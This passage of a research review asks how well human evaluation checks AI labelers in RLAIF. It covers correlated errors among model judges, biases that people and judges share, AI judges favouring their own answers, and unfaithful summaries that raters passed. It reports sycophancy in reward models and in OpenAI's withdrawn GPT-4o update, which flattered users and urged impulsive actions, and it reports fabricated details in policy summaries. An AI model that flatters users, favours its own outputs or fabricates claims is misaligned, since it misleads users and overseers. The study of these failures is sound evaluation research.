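Adding more models helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This resembles checking whether a source supports a summary. The right answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, $\bar\phi$, was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

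$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\phi}$$

The nine models were worth 2.18 independent judges. At the same correlation between errors, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors had been independent. On a test of pairwise preferences, the nine models were worth 1.99 independent judges.

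Difficulty explains only a little of the correlation between the models' errors. Kohli grouped the sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them, then shuffled each model's errors within the groups. This kept each model's error rate at each level of difficulty but removed any other link between the models' errors, and the average correlation fell to 0.06. Dawid and Skene's method didn't make up for the correlated errors. It got 70.7% of the answers right, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote.

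A judge with a different design can still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which output only a probability for each permitted answer. On the errors that one decision model, Jev, made with the most confidence, language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time. Independent errors would have matched 50.3% of the time.

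Some of that overlap may come from mistakes in the human labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong, two judges that are always right will both appear wrong on that 5% of items, and their errors will look perfectly correlated. The items where a model most confidently disagrees with the label are likely to include some of these mistakes. They affect any study that treats human labels as the truth, but are a less plausible explanation for Kim and colleagues' results, which use exam questions with fixed answers.

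### How often people catch a model's errors

The best direct evidence on people and models comes from Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 3,957 questions with reference answers, choosing tasks on which models still made many errors, such as checking facts, spotting deception and recognizing unsafe instructions to a robot. Three people hired online answered each question without AI help, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict.

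People were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, people would also have been right on 62.5% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, but they were right on only 36.7%. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, almost the same as in the second of the 78% cases. The correlation between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash was 0.60.

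By Kohli's formula, a person and a model with a correlation of 0.41 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and two models with a correlation of 0.60 are equivalent to 1.25. People were less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. This is the strongest argument for keeping a human evaluator, because a second model may be more accurate than a person and still catch fewer of the first model's errors.

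People and Sonnet often disagreed in a consistent way. On one group of household robot tasks, people refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe requests that Sonnet correctly accepted, so part of their advantage came from being more cautious in general. On reports from a simulated stock trader, Sonnet was more suspicious, and wrongly labeled as deceptive 31 honest messages that people judged correctly.

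Other studies also find that people and models err differently. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) asked people and four models to detect AI-generated images presented as legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation in which images were judged correctly was 0.66 to 0.84 between two models and 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a model. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), people and models marked the errors they found in summaries. On longer summaries, the overlap between the passages marked by two groups of people was 0.34, where 1 is complete overlap. The overlap between one of those groups and the model Gemma 3 was 0.16. People and models evidently noticed different errors, although even the two human groups often disagreed.

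How many of a model's errors a person catches depends on both the person's accuracy and the correlation between their errors and the model's. The table compares people's accuracy on all items with their accuracy on the items a model got wrong. If the errors were independent, the last two columns would match, apart from chance variation.

| Study | Model's accuracy | People's accuracy, all items | People's accuracy where the model was wrong |
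|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, eight oversight tasks | 65.3% | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | 68.9% | 49.9% | About 29% |
| *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), 89 research pitches | 62.9% | 41.6% | 39% (13 of 33) |
| *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, senior physicians | 90% (36 of 40) | 57.5% | 0 of 4 |

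Errors were close to independent only on the research pitches. Even there, the experts were a weak check on the models. They caught only 39% of the models' errors because they were right on only 42% of pitches overall.

In the rare-disease study, however, the physicians also got wrong every case the model got wrong, which suggests that a second judge may add little. With only four such cases, this could be a coincidence. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports a more encouraging result from a wider range of medical cases. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time.

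The correlation between human and model errors also varies a great deal by task. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found that the errors in human and GPT-5 forecasts had a correlation of 0.22 for the results of social science experiments, but 0.96 for a general forecasting benchmark. The 0.96 may be partly due to surprising events, which make all forecasters wrong in the same direction. Telling the model to reason like a contrarian reduced it to 0.50, so a judge's instructions can affect how independent it is. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and models made similar errors on everyday reasoning problems, where changing a single word could make both more or less accurate.

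None of these studies directly measures the errors that matter most for RLAIF, which are the errors an AI labeler and a human evaluator make when choosing between two answers. Shi and colleagues did include one set of pairwise preferences, where they treated the choice of the person who had taken part in the conversation as the right answer. On the test portion, the human raters' verdict matched that choice only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The raters couldn't see the earlier conversation, so they may have lacked the information they needed.

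Human evaluators can also lose their independence by using AI. Online raters may pass their tasks to a chatbot, which *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* checked for in its own data. Developers may also openly provide AI help to make difficult answers easier to judge. Shi and colleagues tested this by showing another group of raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The researchers didn't assign raters to the two conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the drop. In a second kind of help, Gemini split each question into smaller parts and filled in most of the answers. This raised people's overall accuracy to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

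## Features that sway both people and models

Shi and colleagues found a correlation between human and model errors, but it doesn't show which errors the two judges share. Other researchers have studied features that can win votes without making an answer better, such as a confident tone, extra length, agreement with the user, citations and formatting. If a feature leads both judges to miss the same kind of error, they have a *shared blind spot*. An AI labeler would then reward the error in training, and human evaluators would approve of the result.

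Many of these studies tested only people or only models. Separate studies can show that people and models are each biased toward long answers, for example, but not that both would miss the same errors. To show that, a study must have both judge the same answers.

### Confident tone

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured separately how much people like an output and which errors they find in it. One group of crowdworkers scored outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether each output contained any of ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, stating something false, or misrepresenting information in the request (which the researchers call inconsistency). The 900 outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models.

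The researchers then used the errors to predict the quality scores. Refusals lowered the scores most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered them much less. Harmful content had no measurable effect, but it was too rare in these outputs for a fair test.

People who score quality may give factual errors little weight partly because they aren't looking for them. The group that checked for errors also gave overall scores, and those scores were more closely related to almost every kind of error than the scores from people who only rated quality. But the error checks weren't fully reliable either. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written to a different request, which made it irrelevant but no less true. Crowdworkers still marked these answers as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, so a bad overall impression seems to have influenced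 their judgment of specific errors.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions to write in a cautious or an authoritative tone, or in simple or complex language, producing 1,500 outputs. Because the instructions might have changed how many errors the models made, the researchers needed a more careful count to compare with the crowdworkers' count. They served as the "experts" themselves, checking 300 outputs, and acknowledge that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased.

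| Tone instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, authors | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

These figures leave out refusals. Crowdworkers undercounted both kinds of error in every row, and the gap was widest for authoritative answers. As the tone became more confident, the authors found more factual errors and the crowdworkers marked fewer. The authors' percentages come from only about 50 to 60 outputs per tone, so the rise in their count could be chance. The widening gap between the two groups is less likely to be.

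The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair of outputs and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68. People may like confident answers, or good answers may sound confident. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which may account for part of the correlation. Hosking and colleagues noticed that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. They call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models differed in other ways too.

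All the judges in this study were people, so it can't show whether an AI labeler would have missed the same errors. Some indirect evidence suggests that reward models could learn a preference for assertive answers from human labels. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 answer pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data in terms of 23 features, then tested which features predicted people's choices. A forum summary of the paper lists assertiveness among the predictive features.

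Emotional tone does affect AI judges directly. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cataloged 12 biases in six models that are now old. Rewriting an answer in an emotional tone changed 20% to 35% of the models' verdicts, and the models generally preferred the unemotional version. An emotional tone isn't the same as a confident one, though. Confident tone could plausibly sway both people and AI labelers, but the evidence is much stronger for people.

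### Length and detail

The evidence on length is better because in several studies people and models judged the same answers. In Wu and Aji's experiment, both crowdworkers and GPT-4 sometimes preferred long answers with major errors. The Google evaluators tended to favor longer summaries. In Hosking and colleagues' study, human quality scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive.

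Padding has a smaller effect on models than these results might suggest. Ye and colleagues had a model lengthen answers without improving them, and the six judges changed only 2% to 12% of their verdicts. Some preferred longer answers, while others marked down very wordy ones.

Length matters for a human check if models overvalue it more than people do. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models and a team of trained annotators score the same 5,364 answers and summaries. The models gave longer outputs higher scores, but the link with length effectively disappeared once the researchers accounted for the human scores. The models therefore gave length about as much credit as the human scores would predict.

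Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, went further and estimated several differences between the two kinds of judge at once. They compared six AI judges with human votes on 5,000 queries from Chatbot Arena and human ratings of 2,780 responses from BigGen Bench, a set of varied tasks with detailed scoring guides. Their statistical model is

$$Z^{l} = \beta Z^{h} + \gamma^{\top}X$$

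$Z^h$ is a score for how much people like an answer, $Z^l$ is the AI judge's equivalent, and $X$ is a list of features such as length and bold text. The constant $\beta$ measures how closely the AI judge follows human preferences. $\gamma$ contains a value for each feature, which is positive if the AI judge gives that feature more credit than people do and negative if it gives less.

The value for length was negative for all six judges on both datasets, which means that, by this measure, people rewarded length more than the models did. On Chatbot Arena, it ranged from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano.

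This result needs caution because the equation has no term for random error by the AI judge. If the judge's scores are noisy, length can help predict the human vote even when people and the AI judge give length equal weight, and the method will show a difference that doesn't exist. Spiliopoulou and colleagues ran their regression in the opposite direction, predicting model scores from human ones. Noise in the human scores would tend to exaggerate the models' preference for length, yet the study found almost no excess preference. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that these models favored length much more than people did.

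Human win rates are a weak check on an AI labeler that overvalues length. Human evaluators who like length at least as much as the labeler does will probably prefer the wordy responses of a model trained on its feedback.

### Agreement with the user

A model is *sycophantic* when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma and colleagues tested people and a preference model (also called a reward model) on the same examples of sycophancy.

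"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions and asks for a comment. An Anthropic model wrote two replies to each prompt, one that corrected the user and explained the mistake and one that agreed with the user. To make the sycophantic replies convincing, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each prompt and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. The test therefore shows how judges handle unusually persuasive falsehoods, not typical wrong answers.

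The preference model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 usually favored the truthful explanation over the sycophantic reply. On the hardest misconceptions, however, it favored the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. When the truthful reply was a correction with no explanation, it favored the sycophantic reply 95% of the time across all the misconceptions.

Five crowdworkers also judged each pair of replies, one sycophantic and one truthful with an explanation. They usually chose the truthful reply, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so the sycophantic replies weren't flattering them. The crowdworkers had no internet access and sometimes couldn't tell which of two convincing arguments was false.

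The researchers defined a hard misconception as one that Claude 2 rated as likely to be true. We would expect a preference model from the same developer to do badly on those. People also did worse on them, which is more informative because it means that people and the model tended to rate the same falsehoods as plausible.

This is good evidence that people and the preference model err in the same way, but the model wasn't independent of people, because it was trained on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. Some of its tendency to favor sycophantic replies may have come from the human labels, in which agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of people's choices. Each feature had a modest effect, of about six percentage points or less, and truthful answers also had an advantage.

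Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore looked at whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They used a language model to classify claims and responses in three sets of human preferences. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected judgments from people in five countries.

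The gaps were often, but not always, largest where agreement was appropriate. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Arena voters favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Whether human evaluators would detect a sycophantic policy may therefore depend on who they are and what they judge.

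An AI labeler's instructions can also lead it to reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favor agreement. They had Claude Opus write scoring guides for these values, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

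The team then trained a small Llama model on an AI judge's scores. For each value, they trained one policy with a guide that emphasized the value and another with a guide that emphasized its opposite. The first policies agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, and the opposite policies on 36.9%. The difference was small but went the same way for all 20 values. For 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went both ways, so the problem comes from particular instructions more than from AI labeling in general. Nobody asked people to compare the trained policies, so we don't know whether a human evaluation would have caught the change.

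### The GPT-4o update

One product release shows how user approval can fail to reveal sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

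OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this addition and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because the training signal was partly human, the case can't show what AI labels do on their own.

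Before launch, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users and looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The users seemed to like it, which is unsurprising because the test relied partly on the same kind of rating as the new training signal. If users tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, that preference affects both the training and the test. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

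Some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts. They had experience designing model behavior, knew the company's written guidelines well, and spent a lot of time talking to each new model. Some worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the positive test results. It launched the model because users had liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

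The experts noticed something that the user test didn't detect, probably because they were comparing the model with a standard rather than just deciding whether they liked its answers. We can't judge how reliable such impressions are from one case, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine.

### Citations and formatting

Citations can make an answer look well supported even if nobody checks them. Broken web links, for example, appealed to Anthropic's crowdworkers. To test AI judges for a similar effect, Ye and colleagues added an invented citation to one of two answers. The table shows how often each judge's verdict changed. The first column of figures is a baseline, because the judges sometimes changed their verdicts when they judged the same pair again.

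| AI judge, from Ye and colleagues | Same pair again | Invented citation added | Order of answers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9.4% | 33.8% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2-72B | 9.6% | 22.1% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 21.3% | 22.4% |
| GLM-4 | 11.6% | 20.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 14.4% | 15.4% | 18.2% |
| Claude 3.5 | 8.5% | 13.5% | 16.8% |

Compared with this baseline, the fake citation had a large effect on ChatGPT and almost none on GPT-4-Turbo. Invented books and quotations swayed the models more than web addresses did. Citations can evidently sway both people and models, but these two projects used different answers and different kinds of citation, so we can't tell whether the same citations would sway both.

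For formatting, Maia Polo and colleagues did compare people and models on the same answers. All six AI judges gave bold text more credit than Chatbot Arena's voters did, with values between 0.25 and 0.77. Random error by the AI judges is less likely to explain this result than the one for length, because it would produce this pattern only if the voters disliked bold text. A policy trained on these judges' labels might therefore learn to use more bold than people want, and human evaluators could mark it down.

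### Biases that people and models don't share

Human evaluation can expose a bias that only the AI labeler or only the human evaluators have. If only the AI labeler has it, training rewards something that the evaluators don't especially like, which adds less to the policy's win rate than a shared bias would. If only the evaluators have it, they may prefer a worse policy, but their disagreement with the AI labels would at least give the developer a reason to look more closely.

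People show position effects, as do AI judges, who are often faulted for them (see the last column of the table above). *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic psychology experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Comparing stockings is very different from comparing chatbot answers, but the result is a reason to randomize the order for people as well. Position is less of a worry than tone or length because it isn't part of the answer. If the order is random, position effects add noise to the labels, but the policy can't learn to exploit them.

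Self-preference is a clearer difference between people and models. Ye and colleagues found that Qwen2 gave its own answers an average of 7.64, while other models gave the same answers 6.58. Qwen2 may favor its own work or just be a generous judge. Spiliopoulou and colleagues separated these explanations by controlling for each answer's quality, as scored by people, and each judge's general leniency. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favored their own answers, and the GPT and Claude models also favored answers from others in the same family. Llama 3 8B was harder on its own answers than on those of other models. The effects were small but could change the ranking of two closely matched models.

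The human scores in that study were imperfect. Krippendorff's alpha among the annotators averaged only 0.28, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. The main results held when scores from models in other families replaced the human scores.

Self-preference matters for RLAIF when the labeler and the policy are related, as they were in the Google study, because the labeler may reward the policy for sounding like the labeler. Human evaluators can expose this bias if the style makes the answers worse in a way they notice.

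Maia Polo and colleagues found that people on Chatbot Arena also gave more credit for creative and engaging answers than any of the six AI judges did. They suggest this may be because many visitors go there to play with the models. A policy trained on such a judge's labels could be duller than people would like. A human win rate would be more likely to reveal this than an AI evaluator would, because the six judges had broadly similar biases. On technical queries, the researchers found no significant differences between people and models, though the smaller sample made differences harder to detect. They identified which features were associated with the differences, but not which ones caused them.

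Human and model judges also respond differently to suggestions about their own choices. Wu asked 50 people to compare chatbot answers and explain their choices. The explanation page showed each person the rejected answer as the chosen one four times. People missed the swap 91% of the time, and some praised the answer they had rejected.

Wu then calmly told 15 models that they had preferred the other answer. Nine accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time. But when Wu described their choices correctly and pressed them to switch, the median model did so 91.4% of the time. (This median covers 13 models, because Wu excluded two over a flaw in the test.) The calm test was easier because the models could still see their earlier reasoning. Without that reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false statements, up from 1.5%.

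People's explanations are therefore weak evidence that they chose an answer for good reasons. For AI labelers, the greater risk is a labeling prompt that pushes them toward one answer. Human evaluators never see that prompt, so they can still object to what the policy learned from it.

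## Unfaithful summaries that human raters passed

Unfaithful summaries are hard to catch with a preference vote. Readers can judge fluency from the summary alone, and after reading the source once they can usually tell whether the summary left out the main point. But to judge faithfulness, they have to check each claim against the source. Fabricated claims take the longest to check. Readers can confirm a supported claim as soon as they find the sentence that supports it, but they have to read a whole post to be sure it never gives its author's age.

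General knowledge is of limited help, because a claim can be true and still be unfaithful. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) asked models to turn lists of facts into sentences, and deliberately made some of the facts false. One list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was told to use only the data provided, but it wrote 1620, the battle's actual date.

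Careful checking is also expensive. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2025) cites a cost of more than $30,000 for detailed human ratings of 2,025 summaries, or about $15 each. Lee and colleagues put the cost of one human preference label at $0.67. The detailed ratings covered completeness and conciseness as well as faithfulness, so checking claims explains only part of the gap. But $0.67 pays for little time to check every claim in two summaries.

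### What Google's researchers noticed

Lee and colleagues noticed plausible-sounding fabrications in some of the RLHF policy's summaries where the RLAIF policy had avoided them. One post came from someone with anxiety whose parents wouldn't let them use the family's medical insurance to have their heart checked. Both summaries covered this, but the RLHF policy added that the author was 20 years old, which has no basis in the post. In another case, the RLHF policy wrote that people describe a woman as "boring", when the post said they often describe her as "good".

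The RLAIF policy wrote more run-on sentences, and several of its summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post hadn't asked that. The question is also a fabrication, and it looks like the kind of stock ending that a reward model can overrate.

Evaluators nevertheless split evenly between the two policies on summaries. The fabrications may have been too rare to affect the result, evaluators may have missed them, or they may have noticed the fabrications but disliked the run-on sentences just as much. Lee and colleagues looked into this with a small blind test in which people ranked summaries of 70 posts for accuracy, coverage and coherence. The two policies' scores didn't differ significantly.

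The pattern is therefore unproven, but the test was too small to rule it out. By the standard power calculation for a proportion, a test of 70 independent judgments at the 5% significance level has a 90% chance of detecting a preference only if the split is about 69% to 31% or wider.

An unfaithful detail also appears in an example that the paper presents as a success. In the post, a teenager's mother orders him to return a computer he bought from a friend for 5000kr. He also bought a monitor elsewhere for about 2000kr. The RLAIF summary says he bought "a used gaming-PC for 7000kr", which is roughly the price of the computer and monitor together. Lee and colleagues print the 7000kr price in bold as a salient detail, and describe this summary and the RLHF one as better than the supervised model's, which gives no price.

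The RLHF summary gets both prices right but makes a smaller mistake. It says the teenager needs his mother's permission for purchases over 2000kr, but in the post she says only that he can't make them without telling her. One example can't show how often such errors occur, but it does show that a specific, plausible number can be mistaken for a strength, even by researchers who were looking for fabrications elsewhere.

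### One set of summaries, several sets of judges

*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) measured how much judgments of a summary's faithfulness depend on who checks it and how. OpenAI and Anthropic models wrote three summaries of each of 32 short stories that amateur writers had posted on Reddit. The stories averaged under 800 words, so a person could read one in a few minutes.

Subbiah and colleagues first asked four Mechanical Turk workers and four Upwork workers whether each summary was consistent with its story. A summary passed if at least three of the four workers in a group said yes. The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries, and the Upwork workers passed 64%. Subbiah and colleagues say they passed 45% themselves, although their later results suggest that they rejected 45%.

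They then compared three more careful procedures. In the first, three Upwork workers judged each sentence separately and explained every error they marked. A summary failed if two of them marked the same sentence. In the second, three of the researchers judged whole summaries and discussed their disagreements until they settled on a verdict. This took about ten hours, and before the discussion all three had agreed on only 46% of the summaries. In the third, GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary, and three new Upwork workers wrote down whether they agreed with each listed error before giving a verdict.

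Every procedure found errors that the others missed. The researchers rejected 19 summaries that had passed the sentence-by-sentence check and passed 11 that had failed it. The sentence-by-sentence check had a kappa of 0.36 with the researchers' verdicts and 0.20 with the procedure that used GPT-4, which Subbiah and colleagues call only fair agreement.

The researchers concluded that no single procedure could supply the right answers, so they merged the results of all three. A summary counted as unfaithful if either the sentence-by-sentence workers or the researchers had found an error. The researchers also reviewed the errors that only the workers with GPT-4's suggestions had reported, because those workers had accepted some false suggestions. After the merger, only 36 of the 96 summaries (37.5%) still counted as faithful.

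| Procedure, from Subbiah and colleagues | Summaries passed, of 96 | Unfaithful summaries caught, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Upwork workers, sentence by sentence | 61 | 35 |
| Researchers, whole summaries, with discussion | 53 | 43 |
| Upwork workers with GPT-4's suggestions | 31 | 50 |

The workers with GPT-4's suggestions caught the most, but they also rejected 15 summaries that were faithful by the merged standard.

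The workers who judged summaries sentence by sentence missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful ones, even though they agreed with one another almost perfectly (kappa of 0.85). Most researchers would treat labels with that much agreement as the truth. The errors the workers missed often involved small details or twists of meaning. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband then insults her, but the summary has one man do both. Another summary says the narrator dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day when he is luring a woman to her death, an error that is obvious once someone points it out.

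The merged labels can be disputed. Merging the first two sets of verdicts could only increase the number of summaries labeled unfaithful, and it overruled the researchers on the 11 that they had passed after discussion. Some errors also depend on interpretation. One story is told from the viewpoint of a stray terrier who believes his name is Tomorrow, and the summary's use of that name is labeled an error. But even if a few labels are wrong, the Mechanical Turk workers passed far too many summaries.

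An AI judge also passed most of the unfaithful summaries. When Subbiah and colleagues simply asked Claude 3 whether each summary was consistent with its story, it passed 91 of the 96. The Mechanical Turk workers passed about 93. Together they rejected at most eight summaries, so at least 52 of the 60 unfaithful ones passed both. The workers and Claude 3 clearly shared a blind spot, but they were rating summaries one at a time. In a head-to-head comparison, either might still have leaned toward the more faithful summary.

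### When experts disagree about what counts as an error

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used better-qualified annotators and harder cases. Most of the 11 annotators were experts in detecting such errors, and about half had published research on the subject. Ten models each summarized the same 66 short passages, producing 660 summaries. Bao and colleagues chose passages for which popular automatic detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries.

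They also allowed for the possibility that an unsupported statement might do no harm. The annotators sorted the problems they found into three categories:

- An *unwanted* error contradicts the passage, or adds something that the passage doesn't support and that isn't true.
- A *benign* addition isn't in the passage, but common knowledge or logic supports it and readers may welcome it.
- A *questionable* case is one where the answer depends on whom you ask.

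The ranking of models depends on which categories count as errors. On these hard passages, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained an unwanted error, the fourth-lowest share of the ten models. If questionable and benign cases count too, its share rises to 84% and it falls to joint seventh. Annotators might also disagree about the 7000kr computer. It contradicts the post, but a lenient reader could say that the computer and monitor together did cost about that much.

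The annotators first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements. Agreement in the first round, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was sometimes as low as zero. Bao and colleagues take this as evidence that even experienced professionals can miss errors. Discussion raised agreement considerably. The final alpha was 0.75 for telling unwanted errors from fully faithful summaries, but 0.58 when questionable cases formed a third category. Annotators were free to keep their original view, though some of the increase may still reflect deference to colleagues.

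### Raters who see errors that aren't there

Careless checking produces false alarms as well as misses. *Real-World Summarization* studied hotel "highlights", short advertising lines that a model writes from a hotel's description. It used an existing set of 120 highlights, each judged by 30 people. Every rater had also seen a test item with a deliberately obvious fabrication. Removing everyone who missed it left only 19 to 22 judgments per highlight, so roughly a third of the raters had failed the test. The remaining raters still often disagreed, so the researchers recorded the share who saw a fabrication in each highlight rather than a single verdict.

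For a second test, they paid 124 crowdworkers to mark the exact words that were wrong in 496 highlights. They ran three pilot studies, hired only people with good approval rates and offered a bonus for passing two attention checks, but only 24% passed. Experts at the company reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32.

The false alarms were more common when the hotel description was long. The researchers suspect that workers marked a fact as unsupported when they couldn't find it quickly. That habit would bias a comparison of two policies against the one that includes more detail, even if every detail is correct.

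### Audits of earlier human verdicts

Several research teams have gone back to summaries that people had already judged. Zhang, Feng and Zhou started from the strict definition that most faithfulness tests use, under which one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. They suspected that raters instead pass a summary if most of it is right. If $s_i$ is 1 when the source supports sentence $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the two rules for a summary of $n$ sentences are

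$$F_{\text{strict}} = \min(s_1,\dots,s_n), \qquad F_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i$$

A summary with one bad sentence out of three scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.67 under the average.

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five small open models judge every sentence in four test sets, then checked whether the average or the strict rule better predicted the human verdicts. The average did better for all five models on two of the sets, and for three of the five on the other two. The correlations were modest under both rules. For the most accurate model on the largest set, they were 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the strict rule.

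Errors by the models could create the same pattern, because a single false alarm turns the strict score to 0 but barely changes the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the models' error rates by hand and showed that they were too low to explain the result. They also found that all five models flagged at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had passed, depending on the test set. An annotator checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. In one test set, some of these errors were website boilerplate that had leaked into news summaries, which is less worrying than a fabricated fact.

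In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) rechecked expert judgments of news summaries in two older test sets. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check the summaries, then reviewed cases where the two models and the original label didn't all agree. One of the sets, SummEval, counts a summary as faithful only if three experts all gave it 5 out of 5 for consistency. In 34 of the 100 SummEval cases they reviewed, all three experts had given the summary full marks but both models reported an error. The reviewers agreed with the models in all 34 cases, and in nine of ten similar cases from the other set.

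The review behind this result wasn't blind. The two reviewers, who also wrote the paper, saw the original labels and the models' explanations. The StorySumm workers had already shown that a model's explanation can convince people of errors that don't exist. If the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote settled the case, and two of the five votes came from the models.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, ran a blind audit with results more favorable to the original raters. A group of four models judged 160 summaries and disagreed with the existing label on 63 of them. Two of the researchers then judged the disputed cases without seeing either verdict. They changed 27 of the disputed labels, or 17% of the whole sample, and kept the other 36.

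People also wrongly rejected many summaries that were faithful. Only about 17 of the 160 summaries were originally labeled "faithful", so at least ten of the 27 corrections must have changed a label from "unfaithful" to "faithful".

Neither team rechecked summaries where the models and the original raters agreed, so both audits probably undercount the raters' mistakes and make the models look more accurate than they are.

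### Careful raters do catch errors

People can find most of these errors if they have enough time and a reason to look. The StorySumm researchers caught 43 of 60 unfaithful summaries without any help from a model. Pointing raters to a suspicious passage helps further. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) started from error descriptions that people had written for an earlier dataset, but these often left errors out. A model suggested more candidates, and the annotators, who were also the paper's authors, judged each one. On 150 examples that two annotators checked separately, their kappa was 0.73. Both could usually tell a real error from a false suggestion, even though the earlier writers had overlooked many of the real ones.

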